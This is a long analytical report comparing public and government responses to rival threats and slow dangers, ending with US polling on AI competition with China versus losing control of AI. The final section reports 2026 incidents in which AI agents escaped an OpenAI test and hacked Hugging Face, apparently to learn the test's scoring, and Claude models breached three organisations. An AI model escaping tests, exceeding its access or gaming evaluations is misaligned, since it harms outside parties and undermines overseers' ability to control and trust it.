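Participants in experiments on rivals risk a few dollars at most. After a real attack or disaster, people make choices that affect their own safety, and governments spend billions. However, each of the cases below has several possible explanations.

### Driving instead of flying

After hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people on September 11, 2001, many Americans stopped flying for a while. *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) estimates that about 1,600 of them died on the roads over the next year because they drove instead.

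Americans flew 20% fewer miles in October 2001 than a year earlier, and 12% fewer in December. Before the September 11 attacks, road traffic had been growing by 0.9% a year. It grew by about 3% over the next 12 months, and then growth slowed to 0.5%. The change was largest on rural interstate highways, where people make long trips. Traffic there was 5.2% higher in the last three months of 2001 than a year earlier, compared with growth of 1% before the attacks.

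Gigerenzer then compared fatal crashes with the average for 1996 to 2000, which had been very stable. He raised that average by nine crashes a month, because crashes had been slightly more frequent than usual in 2001 even before September. Crashes exceeded the adjusted average in every month from October 2001 to September 2002, by 1,505 in total. Each fatal crash killed 1.06 people on average, which gives 1,595 additional deaths, about six times the number of passengers who died on the four planes.

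Estimates of the extra road deaths vary widely. Gigerenzer's figures imply about 112 a month in late 2001. *Driving fatalities after 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009) puts the number at 327 a month after allowing for weather, road conditions and longer-term trends, and says the total could be as high as 2,300. Simply extending the trend between 2000 and 2001 gives a similar monthly figure, about 339, or 1,018 over three months. *Driving deaths and injuries post-9/11* (Deonandan and Backwell, 2011) found no appreciable change in the death rate in the first 20 days, although minor injuries increased. That doesn't rule out a rise over the following months, because 20 days is a short period in which to detect a change.

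The extra road deaths after 9/11 are better established than the reason for them. Fear of flying is one possible reason. Cato Unbound's *The Path Well Taken* (2009) cites an estimate that fear reduced demand for air travel by as much as 30%. But flying had also become slower and more annoying, so some people may have chosen to drive without being afraid. Schneier on Security's *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* (2013) quotes an estimate that delays from the new airport security caused 500 or more road deaths a year by encouraging people to drive short distances.

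Stress may also have made people drive worse. Discover's *Terrorism Linked to Traffic Accidents* describes research by Goldstein and Stecklov in which traffic deaths rose 69% three days after attacks that killed more than ten people. In the United States, deaths per mile driven rose by about 4% in late 2001, after falling in the same months of 1999 and 2000. More driving alone would not explain a rise in deaths per mile.

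*Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* questions whether national totals can test Gigerenzer's explanation, because they can't show that the people who died on the roads had given up flying. Some of the more detailed figures do fit his account. Deaths rose more among people driving outside their home state than among those close to home. Driving also increased more in states near New York, and more still in states with a lot of highway per person. Fear seems to have changed behaviour most where people had an easy alternative.

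In Spain, by comparison, people took fewer trains for two months after bombs killed about 200 people on Madrid commuter trains in March 2004, but they did not drive more and road deaths fell. Gigerenzer suggests that Spaniards depended less on cars, could return quickly to good public transport, and had lived with terrorism for decades.

None of this shows that people react more strongly to an enemy. In Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll*, Gigerenzer says that many people also refuse to fly after major plane crashes. He attributes this to dread of events that kill many people at once, with or without an attacker. The danger that people neglected, a car crash, was an immediate risk rather than a long-run one. Gigerenzer notes that driving 12 miles is about as deadly as a nonstop flight across the country, but that comparison uses the normal risk of flying, and in October 2001 nobody knew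 whether more hijackings would follow.

Support for strong government measures also faded. In polls that Cato Unbound cites, almost half of Americans in 2001 strongly agreed that the government must stop terrorism even if it intruded on some people's rights and privacy. By 2003 the share had fallen to 30%. The availability heuristic could explain this decline, but so could a reasonable belief that the danger had passed.

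### Why Americans treated terrorism and climate change differently

Comparing terrorism and climate change, Sunstein pointed out that by 2007 the Iraq war had cost the United States more than economists expected it to pay under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited greenhouse gas emissions.

Sunstein thought Americans were roughly comparing costs and benefits. They expected measures against terrorism to make them safer soon and at an acceptable price, whereas climate policy seemed expensive and unlikely to help them in the near future. He argued that several psychological tendencies distorted this comparison. September 11 gave Americans an example that came easily to mind. They also tended to think about how terrible an outcome would be and ignore how unlikely it was, which is called probability neglect. Outrage at the attackers increased support for action, and short-sightedness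 reduced support for policies whose benefits would come later.

The figures do not show how much Americans would knowingly have paid to fight terrorism, because officials had predicted a far cheaper war and the war had aims besides preventing attacks. Kyoto set no emission limits for developing countries, and much of the benefit of American cuts would have gone to people abroad, so someone who cared only about Americans could have opposed the treaty without misjudging any probability. Comparing only terrorism and climate change also cannot show whether people responded differently because of outrage, vividness or delay.

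But his account makes a prediction that can be tested against other cases. He expected Americans to support major action on climate change only under one of two conditions, neither of which involved an enemy. Either the action would have to seem cheap, or new information, perhaps from a memorable disaster, would have to convince them that they would benefit fairly soon.

### The price of preventing an attack

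To judge whether the United States overreacted to terrorism, one needs to know what its spending achieved. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, calculated that domestic spending on counterterrorism rose by about $75 billion a year after 2001, from about $25 billion. They then worked out how many attacks there would have to be each year, if there were no security measures at all, for the extra money to pay for itself:

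attacks needed per year = yearly cost / (loss per attack × share of the risk removed)

They assumed that the new spending removed half of the risk and older security measures and a more watchful public removed another 45%. The losses in the table include indirect ones, such as cancelled travel.

| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 |
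| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 |
| September 11 | $200 billion | 0.75 (three every four years) |
| Nuclear bomb at a major port | $1 trillion | 0.15 (one every seven years or so) |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station, New York | $5 trillion | 0.03 (one every 33 years or so) |

In the twelve years after September 11, Islamist terrorists killed 19 people in the United States. Mueller and Stewart concluded that the increase in security spending was probably too large. In *Terror, Security, and Money*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) estimated that, to be justified, the spending would need to stop 1,667 attacks a year like the attempted car bombing in Times Square. In 2014 they valued such an attack at about $500 million, the same as the Boston bombing, which reduced the number needed to the hundreds.

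The bottom row of the table matters most to a defender of the spending. If there were a 3% chance each year of a nuclear bomb in New York and the money halved that chance, that benefit alone would cover the $75 billion. Mueller and Stewart think the chance is very small, but nobody can measure it from past attacks because no such attack has happened. So the argument is partly about an unlikely catastrophe, not just about how people react to familiar bombings.

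A simpler method is to count only deaths. *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014) estimated total domestic counterterrorism spending at $100 billion a year. It valued each life at $14 million, twice the usual figure, because people dread terrorism more than familiar dangers. To justify its cost, the spending would have to prevent about 7,000 deaths a year. The Cato Institute (2022) repeated the calculation with different figures and got 4,800. By then, Islamist terrorists had killed about five people a year in the United States since 2001, and far-right and racist terrorists had killed seven or eight.

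Mueller and Stewart's list of safety regulations complicates the idea that governments pay more to save lives when there is an enemy. Seat belts and air bags cost about $140,000 for each life saved, but a limit on arsenic in workplaces cost $181 million and rules for household waste dumps cost $32 billion. The most expensive rules mostly concern chemicals that cause harm slowly and invisibly, with nobody intending it. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling has argued that lists like this exaggerate the cost of such rules, partly because they discount deaths that would happen decades later. Even so, the list suggests that American regulators did not ignore every danger without an enemy.

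The main reply to Mueller and Stewart is that few people die from terrorism because counterterrorism spending works. They say others might find this "a very considerable stretch". They cite the 54 Islamist plots or attacks in the United States that had come to light since 2001, most of them far too small to do $500 million of damage. Officials often claimed to have secretly stopped other plots, but when the journalist Dana Priest asked for examples she could publish, even in general terms, she received none. Some suspects were briefly imprisoned for lesser crimes, and none of them appeared in a later terrorism case.

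This evidence is useful but covers only people whom the authorities noticed. Someone who considered an attack and gave up leaves no record. Terrorists also adapt to defences. If a government removed its airport scanners because nobody had recently bombed a plane, somebody might try it, so the past rate of attacks could be a poor guide to the rate without that spending. Adaptation also makes some defences less valuable, because a terrorist who can't get a bomb onto a plane may take it to a railway station.

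Mueller and Stewart's method can justify spending against deliberate adversaries. They calculate that the Los Angeles police would justify their $1.3 billion budget by saving 185 lives a year, which seems plausible in a city with about 300 murders a year. Conversable Economist's *Putting Terrorism Risks in Context* (2014) accepts that people might reasonably pay more to prevent a death from terrorism than one from cancer or traffic, but says this doesn't justify "a blank check". Doubling the value placed on each life, in line with Viscusi's survey, halves the number of deaths that counterterrorism spending must prevent, but the spending falls short by much more than a factor of two. It is hard to defend unless it deterred a great many attacks or made an enormous one less likely.

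A large budget does not prove that the public demanded it. Mueller and Stewart argue that politicians worry too much about seeming weak, and that voters have often accepted a restrained response to terrorism.

### Sputnik and the politicians

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In popular accounts, the launch frightened Americans into action. Congress did respond within a year, creating NASA and passing the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion for student loans, science and language teaching, and other programmes. Congress also sharply increased the National Science Foundation's budget.

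There is much less evidence that the public panicked. In *The Beginning of the Space Age and American Public Opinion*, Donald Michael (1960) reviewed the polls and concluded that ordinary people were less disturbed than politicians and journalists had claimed. Many people thought the launch had damaged American prestige but were not particularly afraid of it. Newsweek's correspondent in Boston reported widespread indifference.

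Some leaders had reasons to encourage alarm. Lyndon Johnson, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, opened hearings on the country's missile and satellite programmes that November. His aide George Reedy had told him the issue could hurt the Republicans and help make him president. President Eisenhower tried to calm people. He had secret photographs from spy planes and thought the country was safer than his critics said, but he could not publish the evidence.

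The education law had a similar history. Its main sponsors, Senator Lister Hill and Representative Carl Elliott, had wanted more federal money for education before Sputnik, but such proposals had failed for years. Stewart McClure, a Senate committee clerk, suggested presenting the new bill as a defence measure. Sputnik made it easier to pass a bill that its supporters already wanted for other reasons.

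So Sputnik is better evidence that a rival can help politicians win support for spending than that a rival frightens the public. It doesn't show that rivalry alone was enough. A rocket that could launch a satellite could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, so the launch revealed a military danger as well as a loss of prestige. The launch was also sudden and memorable, and people with a radio could hear the satellite's beeps. Congress already knew how to pay for the remedies, such as rockets and scholarships. A natural event that was as dangerous, sudden and memorable, with remedies as familiar, might also have produced a large response.

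### Votes for relief, not prevention

Politicians have less reason to spend on preparing for disasters than on relief afterward. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared US federal disaster spending with county results in presidential elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief, but not for spending on preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage.

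A president who wants votes would therefore do better to wait for the flood, although preventing the damage would be much cheaper. This is some of the best evidence that democracies neglect future dangers, because it comes from actual votes rather than polls. But the counties that received the most money for preparation may have differed from others in ways that also affected their votes or the damage they suffered. The $15 is also an average, so some flood walls may be poor investments.

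The results also don't show that voters care little about the future. People know when they receive money after a storm, but they may never learn why their houses stayed dry. They may also credit local officials for work that the federal government paid for. Better information might help with both problems, but it would do little if voters simply gave less weight to later benefits.

Neither case involved a rival, so the absence of an enemy cannot explain why voters preferred relief to preparation. Counterterrorism makes the pattern more puzzling, because airport security is also preparation, and governments spent lavishly on it. Having an enemy may have made prevention more popular, but the memory of September 11 may have done so too. Researchers could separate these two explanations by comparing support for flood defences just after a terrible flood with support for airport security just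 after an attack.

### The treaty that protected the ozone layer

Governments have sometimes acted early against a slow danger that nobody intended. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer. This layer of the upper atmosphere blocks much of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. The gases are invisible and last for decades, and most of the harm would come later. In 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut their production, and every country has since joined. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

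The most important reason for the treaty's success was probably its low cost relative to its benefits. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that carrying it out would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. At those figures, cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if other countries did little. American climate policy has never appeared to offer Americans such large benefits relative to its cost.

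Chemical companies could also develop substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had opposed regulation but came out in favour of international limits in 1986. People could keep their refrigerators and spray cans, so governments did not have to ask voters to change how they lived. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the switch.

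Visible evidence may also have hastened the treaty. In 1985, British scientists reported that the ozone above their Antarctic station was thinning drastically each spring, and satellite images soon showed the "ozone hole" to the public. But some governments had already acted on a chemical theory. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, seven years before anyone reported the hole. And when governments signed the treaty, scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole.

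The treaty fits Sunstein's prediction well, since action cost little and a memorable discovery had made the danger seem real. It also shows that governments can deal with a distant danger without having an enemy. Rivalry did play some part, though. American chemical companies feared that regulation at home would help their European competitors, so they had a reason to want rules that applied to everybody.

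### Whether one worry pushes out another

The finite pool of worry hypothesis holds that people can only worry so much, so when they worry more about one danger, they worry less about others. COVID-19 was an unusually good test of this because it was frightening and immediate. If the hypothesis is right, people should have become less worried about climate change in 2020.

In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same British people in April 2019 and June 2020. Respondents' concern about climate change did not fall. Because the researchers surveyed the same people both times, a change in who answered can't have hidden a decline. With only two surveys, however, they could have missed a brief fall at the start of the first lockdown. Other events between the surveys, such as the large climate protests of 2019,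 might also have increased concern and cancelled out an effect of the pandemic.

In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, Sisco and colleagues (2023) used surveys and social media posts to study worry and attention separately. As people paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less to climate change, but they did not worry less about the climate as they worried more about the virus. If anything, the two worries tended to rise together. One danger may make people more anxious about others, or something else, such as bad news in general or a person's mood, may affect both worries.

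The distinction also helps interpret older evidence. Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen found in 2010 that when unemployment rose in an American state, people there searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". Someone who stops searching for a danger may still be just as worried about it. They also found survey evidence that concern about the climate fell as unemployment rose, which fits the idea of a finite pool of worry better than the pandemic results do. But people who lose their jobs may become less willing to pay for climate policy even if their capacity for worry is unchanged.

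Attention can affect policy even if worry stays the same. Parliaments have limited time for debate and newspapers have limited space on the front page, so a crisis can delay action on a slow danger that people still care about. Some critics similarly complain that talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from present harms. We can't tell from the pandemic studies whether a rival would take up more attention than another kind of crisis, because a virus is not a competitor. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same people through a confrontation with a rival state and through a natural disaster that received as much news coverage.

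## What surveys show about AI rivalry and losing control of AI

If rivals alarm people more than long-run risks do, we would expect Americans to worry more about a Chinese lead in AI than about losing control of the technology. Survey answers from 2018 gave this some support. In recent surveys, most Americans still want their country to lead, but most choose caution over speed when they have to pick one.

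### The 2018 survey

In 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how likely each of 15 global risks was and how much damage it would do. On average, respondents put the likelihood of harmful consequences from AI at 45%, compared with 60% for both terrorist attacks and conflict between major countries. They also expected AI to do less damage, giving it an average impact score of 2.29, compared with 2.62 for terrorism and 2.68 for conflict (Appendix C of the survey report).

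Both of the higher-rated dangers involve an enemy, which fits the popular claim, but the rest of the list fits it less well. Respondents rated natural disasters the most likely of all the risks (69%), and gave both natural disasters (2.87) and extreme weather higher impact scores than terrorism or conflict. "Failure to address climate change" had the lowest impact score of the 15, at 2.25, although climate change makes extreme weather worse. Weber's student found the same split in ratings of dread. People seem to have given high ratings to dangers they could picture, whether or not anyone intended them.

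The descriptions of the risks also favoured conflict. *Appendix B* shows that "conflict between major countries" included economic disputes, so a trade war would have counted. The AI item covered both intended and unintended harm, so someone who feared a hostile state's use of AI could also have rated it highly. The item is therefore a poor measure of how people felt about losing control of AI.

Zhang and Dafoe, who also tested messages about an arms race on these respondents, came closer to a direct comparison when they asked about 13 problems in governing AI. Respondents gave a US–China arms race a 60% chance of affecting large numbers of Americans. They gave the same chance to a failure of "value alignment" (making AI systems act in line with human values) and 55% to the failure of a critical AI system. They also rated the three problems about equally important (2.52, 2.55 and 2.47, respectively).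 So when both dangers came from AI, respondents didn't clearly rate the one involving a rival as more likely or more important, even in 2018.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Some pollsters have since asked about American leadership by itself. The policy research organisation RAND did so in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), and Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) includes a similar question. Others made respondents choose between caution and speed. Fox News did this with voters in December 2025, and the polling firm Change Research did it the following April, as Swartz (2026) describes in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

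Gallup asked both kinds of question in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that focuses on American competitiveness. Vigers and Lall report the answers in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) includes several questions about loss of control itself.

Four more polls followed a series of incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI systems broke into outside computers. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports one commissioned by Politico, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers another. The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, ran the third, whose results appear in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans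 say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers the fourth, which was for ABC News and the Washington Post.

In the table, quotation marks show a pollster's own words, and the other questions are paraphrases.

| Source | Pollster or sponsor | Dates | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | RAND, using its own income and donations | Spring 2025 | 2,000 Americans | How important it is for the US to be the world leader in AI, from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest") | 72% chose 6 or more |
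| Vigers and Lall | Gallup and SCSP | 2025 | US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slows, or develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% keep the rules, 9% go faster |
| Fox News | Two polling firms for Fox News | December 12–15, 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage the risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
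| Swartz | Change Research | April 3–7, 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Whether to have stricter AI rules even if the US might lose its lead to China | A majority for stricter rules |
| AI Policy Institute | AI Policy Institute | June 10–11, 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Agree or disagree that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and Congress should ensure that somebody addresses it | 84% agree, 7% disagree |
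| Pew Research Center | Pew Research Center | June 22–28, 2026 | 3,488 adults | How important it is "for the U.S. to be the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence" | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
| The Blaze | Public First for Politico | September 13–15, 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity, and whether to pause its development | 63% see at least a moderate risk; 48% pause, 31% continue |
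| CBS News | YouGov for CBS News | September 16–18, 2026 | 2,051 adults | Several questions on the pace and dangers of AI and on competing with China | Most want to slow down, and most say the US must develop AI faster than China |
| Los Angeles Times | Associated Press and NORC | September 24–28, 2026 | 2,140 adults | How important various aims should be in the government's approach to AI | About 80% call human control extremely or very important; slightly under half say so of competing with China |
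| The Pulse of NH | Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post | October 9–13, 2026 | 2,545 adults | How great the risk of various harms is as AI grows | 73% see a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, 33% of human extinction |

The AP-NORC result is the most direct evidence against the popular claim, because the same people rated both human control of AI and competition with China. The share who gave high priority to human control was about 30 points larger than the share who gave it to competition with China. They gave protecting workers about as much priority as human control, and about half rated promoting innovation highly. Several of the other results seem to conflict with one another, but most of these conflicts come from differences in how the pollsters asked their questions.

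### Wanting both

When people rate AI leadership and safety separately, they can support both. In the Gallup survey, 79% of adults said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% wanted to keep the safety rules even if that slowed development. At least 59% of adults must therefore have held both views (79 + 80 − 100).

Swartz found the same combination in a Change Research survey from March 2025. Most voters supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development, but most also preferred stricter rules at home, even if these made American companies less competitive. These views are compatible because voters can want America to stay ahead without accepting every means of doing so.

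The CBS News respondents who wanted to slow AI down and also develop it faster than China could get both if China slowed down too, or if America were so far ahead that it could lose some ground and still lead. But only 12% of Americans told Pew Research Center that the United States was more advanced than China in AI, while 36% thought China was more advanced. That leaves some agreement with China as the obvious way to get both, but voters are divided about working with other countries. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) describes a May 2026 Fox News poll in which 51% of voters preferred to coordinate with other countries on AI and 49% preferred to act alone.

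### The choice of cut-off

The difference between RAND's 72% and Pew's 43% could come entirely from which answers each organisation counted, so it doesn't show that enthusiasm for American leadership fell in the year or so between the surveys. RAND counted everyone who chose 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. If it had counted only those who chose 9 or 10, its figure would have been 44.5%. Pew Research Center (2026) offered labels instead of numbers, and its figure would have been 77% if it had also counted people who said "somewhat important".

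The same problem affects questions about catastrophe. The 63% in the Politico poll who saw at least a moderate risk to humanity is made up of 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy it, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Without the last group, the total is 37%, close to the 33% in the ABC poll who saw a high risk of extinction.

### What the choice includes

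Forced-choice questions are a better test than separate ratings, but only if respondents know what they would be giving up. Fox News asked people to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. It did not tell them that being careful would let China win, and few people would object to care in general. Gallup asked about slower development but did not mention a rival.

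Change Research ran the best of the three tests because it stated the downside most plainly, telling respondents that stricter rules might give China the lead. A majority still chose the rules, and more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. But "might" let respondents hope that China would not take the lead, and they could want stricter rules for many reasons, such as fear for their jobs or their personal data. Gallup combined AI safety with data security in its question and did not ask which rules people had in mind. Majorities for regulation therefore include an unknown number of people who have never thought about losing control of AI.

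Answers also depend on the alternative offered. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 63% chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 21% did. Support for banning local data centers fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data center with safeguards. Support for government oversight stayed above half, ranging from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question.

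The institute's figure of 84% support for action on loss of control probably overstates people's conviction. The institute asked respondents whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement, and some people agree with almost anything. The statement also combined two claims, that the risk is serious and that Congress should act. The sample came from people who sign up for online surveys, although the institute gave less weight to those who failed attention checks. The AP-NORC poll had none of these weaknesses. NORC recruits its panel by random selection, and respondents rated a goal instead of agreeing or disagreeing with a statement, yet the result was similar, at about 80%.

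Some sponsors also had a stake in the result. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll from the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers whose livelihoods AI threatens. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that most Americans wanted expert-level AI never built, or built only once developers had confirmed they could control it. TIME reported an earlier poll in which a large majority of voters doubted the case for racing to build ever more powerful AI "unconstrained by domestic regulations", a phrase that makes the race easy to reject. But Fox News and the Associated Press have no obvious reason to favour caution, and their polls point in the same direction.

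### Ambition and fear

A more important weakness of the AP-NORC comparison, for the claim about rivals, is that it compares an ambition, "competing with China," with avoiding a danger, "keeping AI under human control." A person could care little about being first and still fear what China might do with advanced AI. A fairer comparison would be between losing control of AI and a hostile state using AI to attack the United States.

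When pollsters do ask about rivals as a danger, the numbers are higher. RAND asked people how concerned they would be if China became the world leader in AI, and 72% chose 6 or more out of 10, including 38% who chose 10. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 87% of Americans considered AI attacks by foreign governments at least somewhat likely. The AI Policy Institute found that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, only about ten points more than the 77% and 74% who supported keeping AI from America's adversaries.

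RAND's results also suggest that fear of a Chinese lead has little to do with AI itself. People who knew more about AI considered American leadership more important, even after RAND controlled for sex, age and education, but they were no more or less worried about China. RAND concluded that this worry comes from people's general view of China. If so, it should rise and fall with US-China relations, regardless of developments in AI.

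Expecting to lose the AI race may also lead some people to give it less priority. According to Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025), only 15% of Americans were confident that their country would have the most advanced AI in ten years.

Respondents lost nothing by giving these answers, even when they said they would give up a lead over China. A better question would be whether they would still want strict controls if these put the United States six months behind China, then two years, then five. The delay at which support fell below half would be much more informative than another poll showing 80% support.

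### Parties and ages

Democrats and Republicans disagree more about the rival than about control. The table gives the percentages who chose each answer.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Youngest group | Oldest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US leadership in AI is extremely or very important (Pew Research Center, June 2026) | 34 | 54 | 26 (under 30) | 56 (65 and over) |
| Regulation should protect the public before promoting innovation (Balara, May 2026) | 83 | 77 | 66 (under 30) | 88 (65 and over) |
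| More concerned than excited about AI (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 61 | 52 | 41 (under 35) | 73 (65 and over) |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September 2026) | 76 | 54 | 70 (under 30) | 60 (60 and over) |
| AI is bad for society (The Pulse of NH, October 2026) | 63 | 47 | 65 (under 30) | 53 (40 and over) |

The parties were 20 points apart on leadership. The AI Policy Institute found that 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans wanted Congress to act against loss of control, a gap of five points. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of both parties prioritised human control, but Republicans were more likely than Democrats to prioritise competing with China. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also found AI far less divisive than most political issues. There is less agreement about pausing AI development. In the Politico poll, 58% of voters on the left wanted to pause it and 28%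 wanted to continue, compared with 44% and 40% on the right.

Pew found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China was already more advanced in AI (43% against 30%), yet less likely to consider American leadership very important. The same was true of women compared with men. So whether people want to beat China depends on more than whether they think it is ahead. President Trump has said the country is in a race for global dominance in AI, and Republicans may be following him, or he may be saying what they already thought.

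Older people care much more about leading in AI. Many of them were young adults during the Cold War, which could make a contest with another great power seem more natural or more dangerous. But in the May and June surveys, older voters were also more concerned about AI and keener to protect the public, so they may just have stronger views on AI in general.

The pattern reversed in the autumn polls, when younger people were more likely to say that AI was developing too fast and was bad for society. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) gives the AP-NORC figures by age. The summer's events may have alarmed the young more than the old, but that can't be the whole explanation, because voters under 30 were already more likely than those over 65 to prefer careful development in the Fox News poll of December 2025. Young people may dislike the pace of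 AI without trusting the government to regulate it.

### Other countries

There is less survey evidence from outside the United States. Zhang and Dafoe compared their American results with those of Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, on whether AI and robots need careful management. In the EU 88% agreed, ranging from 75% in Romania to 96% in the Netherlands, compared with 82% of Americans. Among people who gave an opinion, 93% agreed in both places. The overall gap arose because 12% of Americans had no opinion, compared with 5% of Europeans, so it isn't evidence that hoping to win an AI race makes Americans less cautious.

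The statement did not mention a rival, so respondents did not have to weigh careful management against falling behind. Asking people to make this trade-off in countries with no chance of leading in AI would help test how much relative gains matter. Few Greeks expect Greece to overtake China in AI, so if they were as willing as Americans to accept risks to stay ahead, national victory would be an unlikely reason. They might be siding with an ally, and a pollster would need to ask about that.

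### AI as a voting issue

An aim that 80% of people call very important can still have little influence on how they vote. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument between May 29 and June 3, 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters surveyed, left AI out of their top two.

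This result is too weak to show that voters don't care. Each voter could name only two issues, and someone who can't pay the rent may put prices first but still care about human extinction. Voters may also see no point in voting on an issue they trust nobody to handle. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said they trusted neither party on AI, as did 49% in the ABC poll. "Likely" also had no date attached, so some respondents may have been thinking of a distant century.

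Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their lives. He points out that voters opposed bans on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI has already had the most effect. This finding fits Weber's view that experience persuades people more than description does, though it concerns jobs rather than loss of control. The figures would also fit Robin Hanson's idea that people endorse noble principles about remote matters and then do little.

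However, AI's low salience does not support the claim that threats from rivals move people more. The 6% counts everyone who named AI for any reason, including worry about a Chinese lead. If rivalry moved votes much more than other dangers, AI should have ranked higher. The survey behind Trippenbach and colleagues' paper found a similarly low ranking in five countries a year earlier. The ranking may rise, since 74% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue.

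### The break-ins of 2026

Until July 2026, people had to rely mostly on films to picture AI out of control. That month, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped from a test that OpenAI was running and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, and that their main aim was apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked.

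Anthropic later disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Pointer reports that AI agents also targeted research institutions and government agencies in those months. None of these incidents was a lasting loss of control, and they did not harm most Americans. But they had dates, places and named victims, so loss of control was no longer only a prediction.

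Losing control of AI may still seem remote to the public. In the ABC poll, conducted about three months after the Hugging Face attack, 73% of adults saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, but only 33% saw a high risk of extinction. The availability heuristic would predict this gap, because people had seen hacking in the news but had no example of extinction to recall. The gap is also reasonable, since many possible hacks would not cause extinction. The question also did not specify whether the AI would be acting alone or on a criminal's orders. CBS News asked about these separately and found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but even more worried about people using the models to harm others. People still seem to worry more when a human is responsible, though misuse is also more familiar, which may explain the difference.

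Films also still influence how people think about AI. A truck driver the Associated Press interviewed about its poll said his main concern was losing his job. When he talked about AI escaping control, he brought up *The Terminator* and said people relate to it. He is only one man, but his answer is what Agar and Vilaça's argument about Skynet would predict.

The September and October polls covered worry, risk and priorities, but not when people expect loss of control, where it would happen or whom it would hurt. Without those questions, the polls can't show whether people consider it distant. Someone can call human control extremely important whether they think it will be in danger next year or in 2080.

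### Before and after July

Large majorities of Americans already preferred caution before the break-ins, according to the Gallup and Fox News polls of 2025 and the AI Policy Institute's survey of June 2026, so the break-ins did not cause the public to switch from favoring a race to favoring caution. Worry about AI had also grown before the attack on Hugging Face. In December 2025, 63% of voters told Fox News they were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier.

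It is much harder to say whether the break-ins added to the worry. In The Argument's June poll, 27% of registered voters said extinction was likely, and in ABC's October poll, 33% of all adults said the risk was high. With samples of this size, the six-point difference is unlikely to be chance, but it could come from the different populations and questions. Someone who puts the odds at one in ten could reasonably say that the risk is high but that extinction is not likely.

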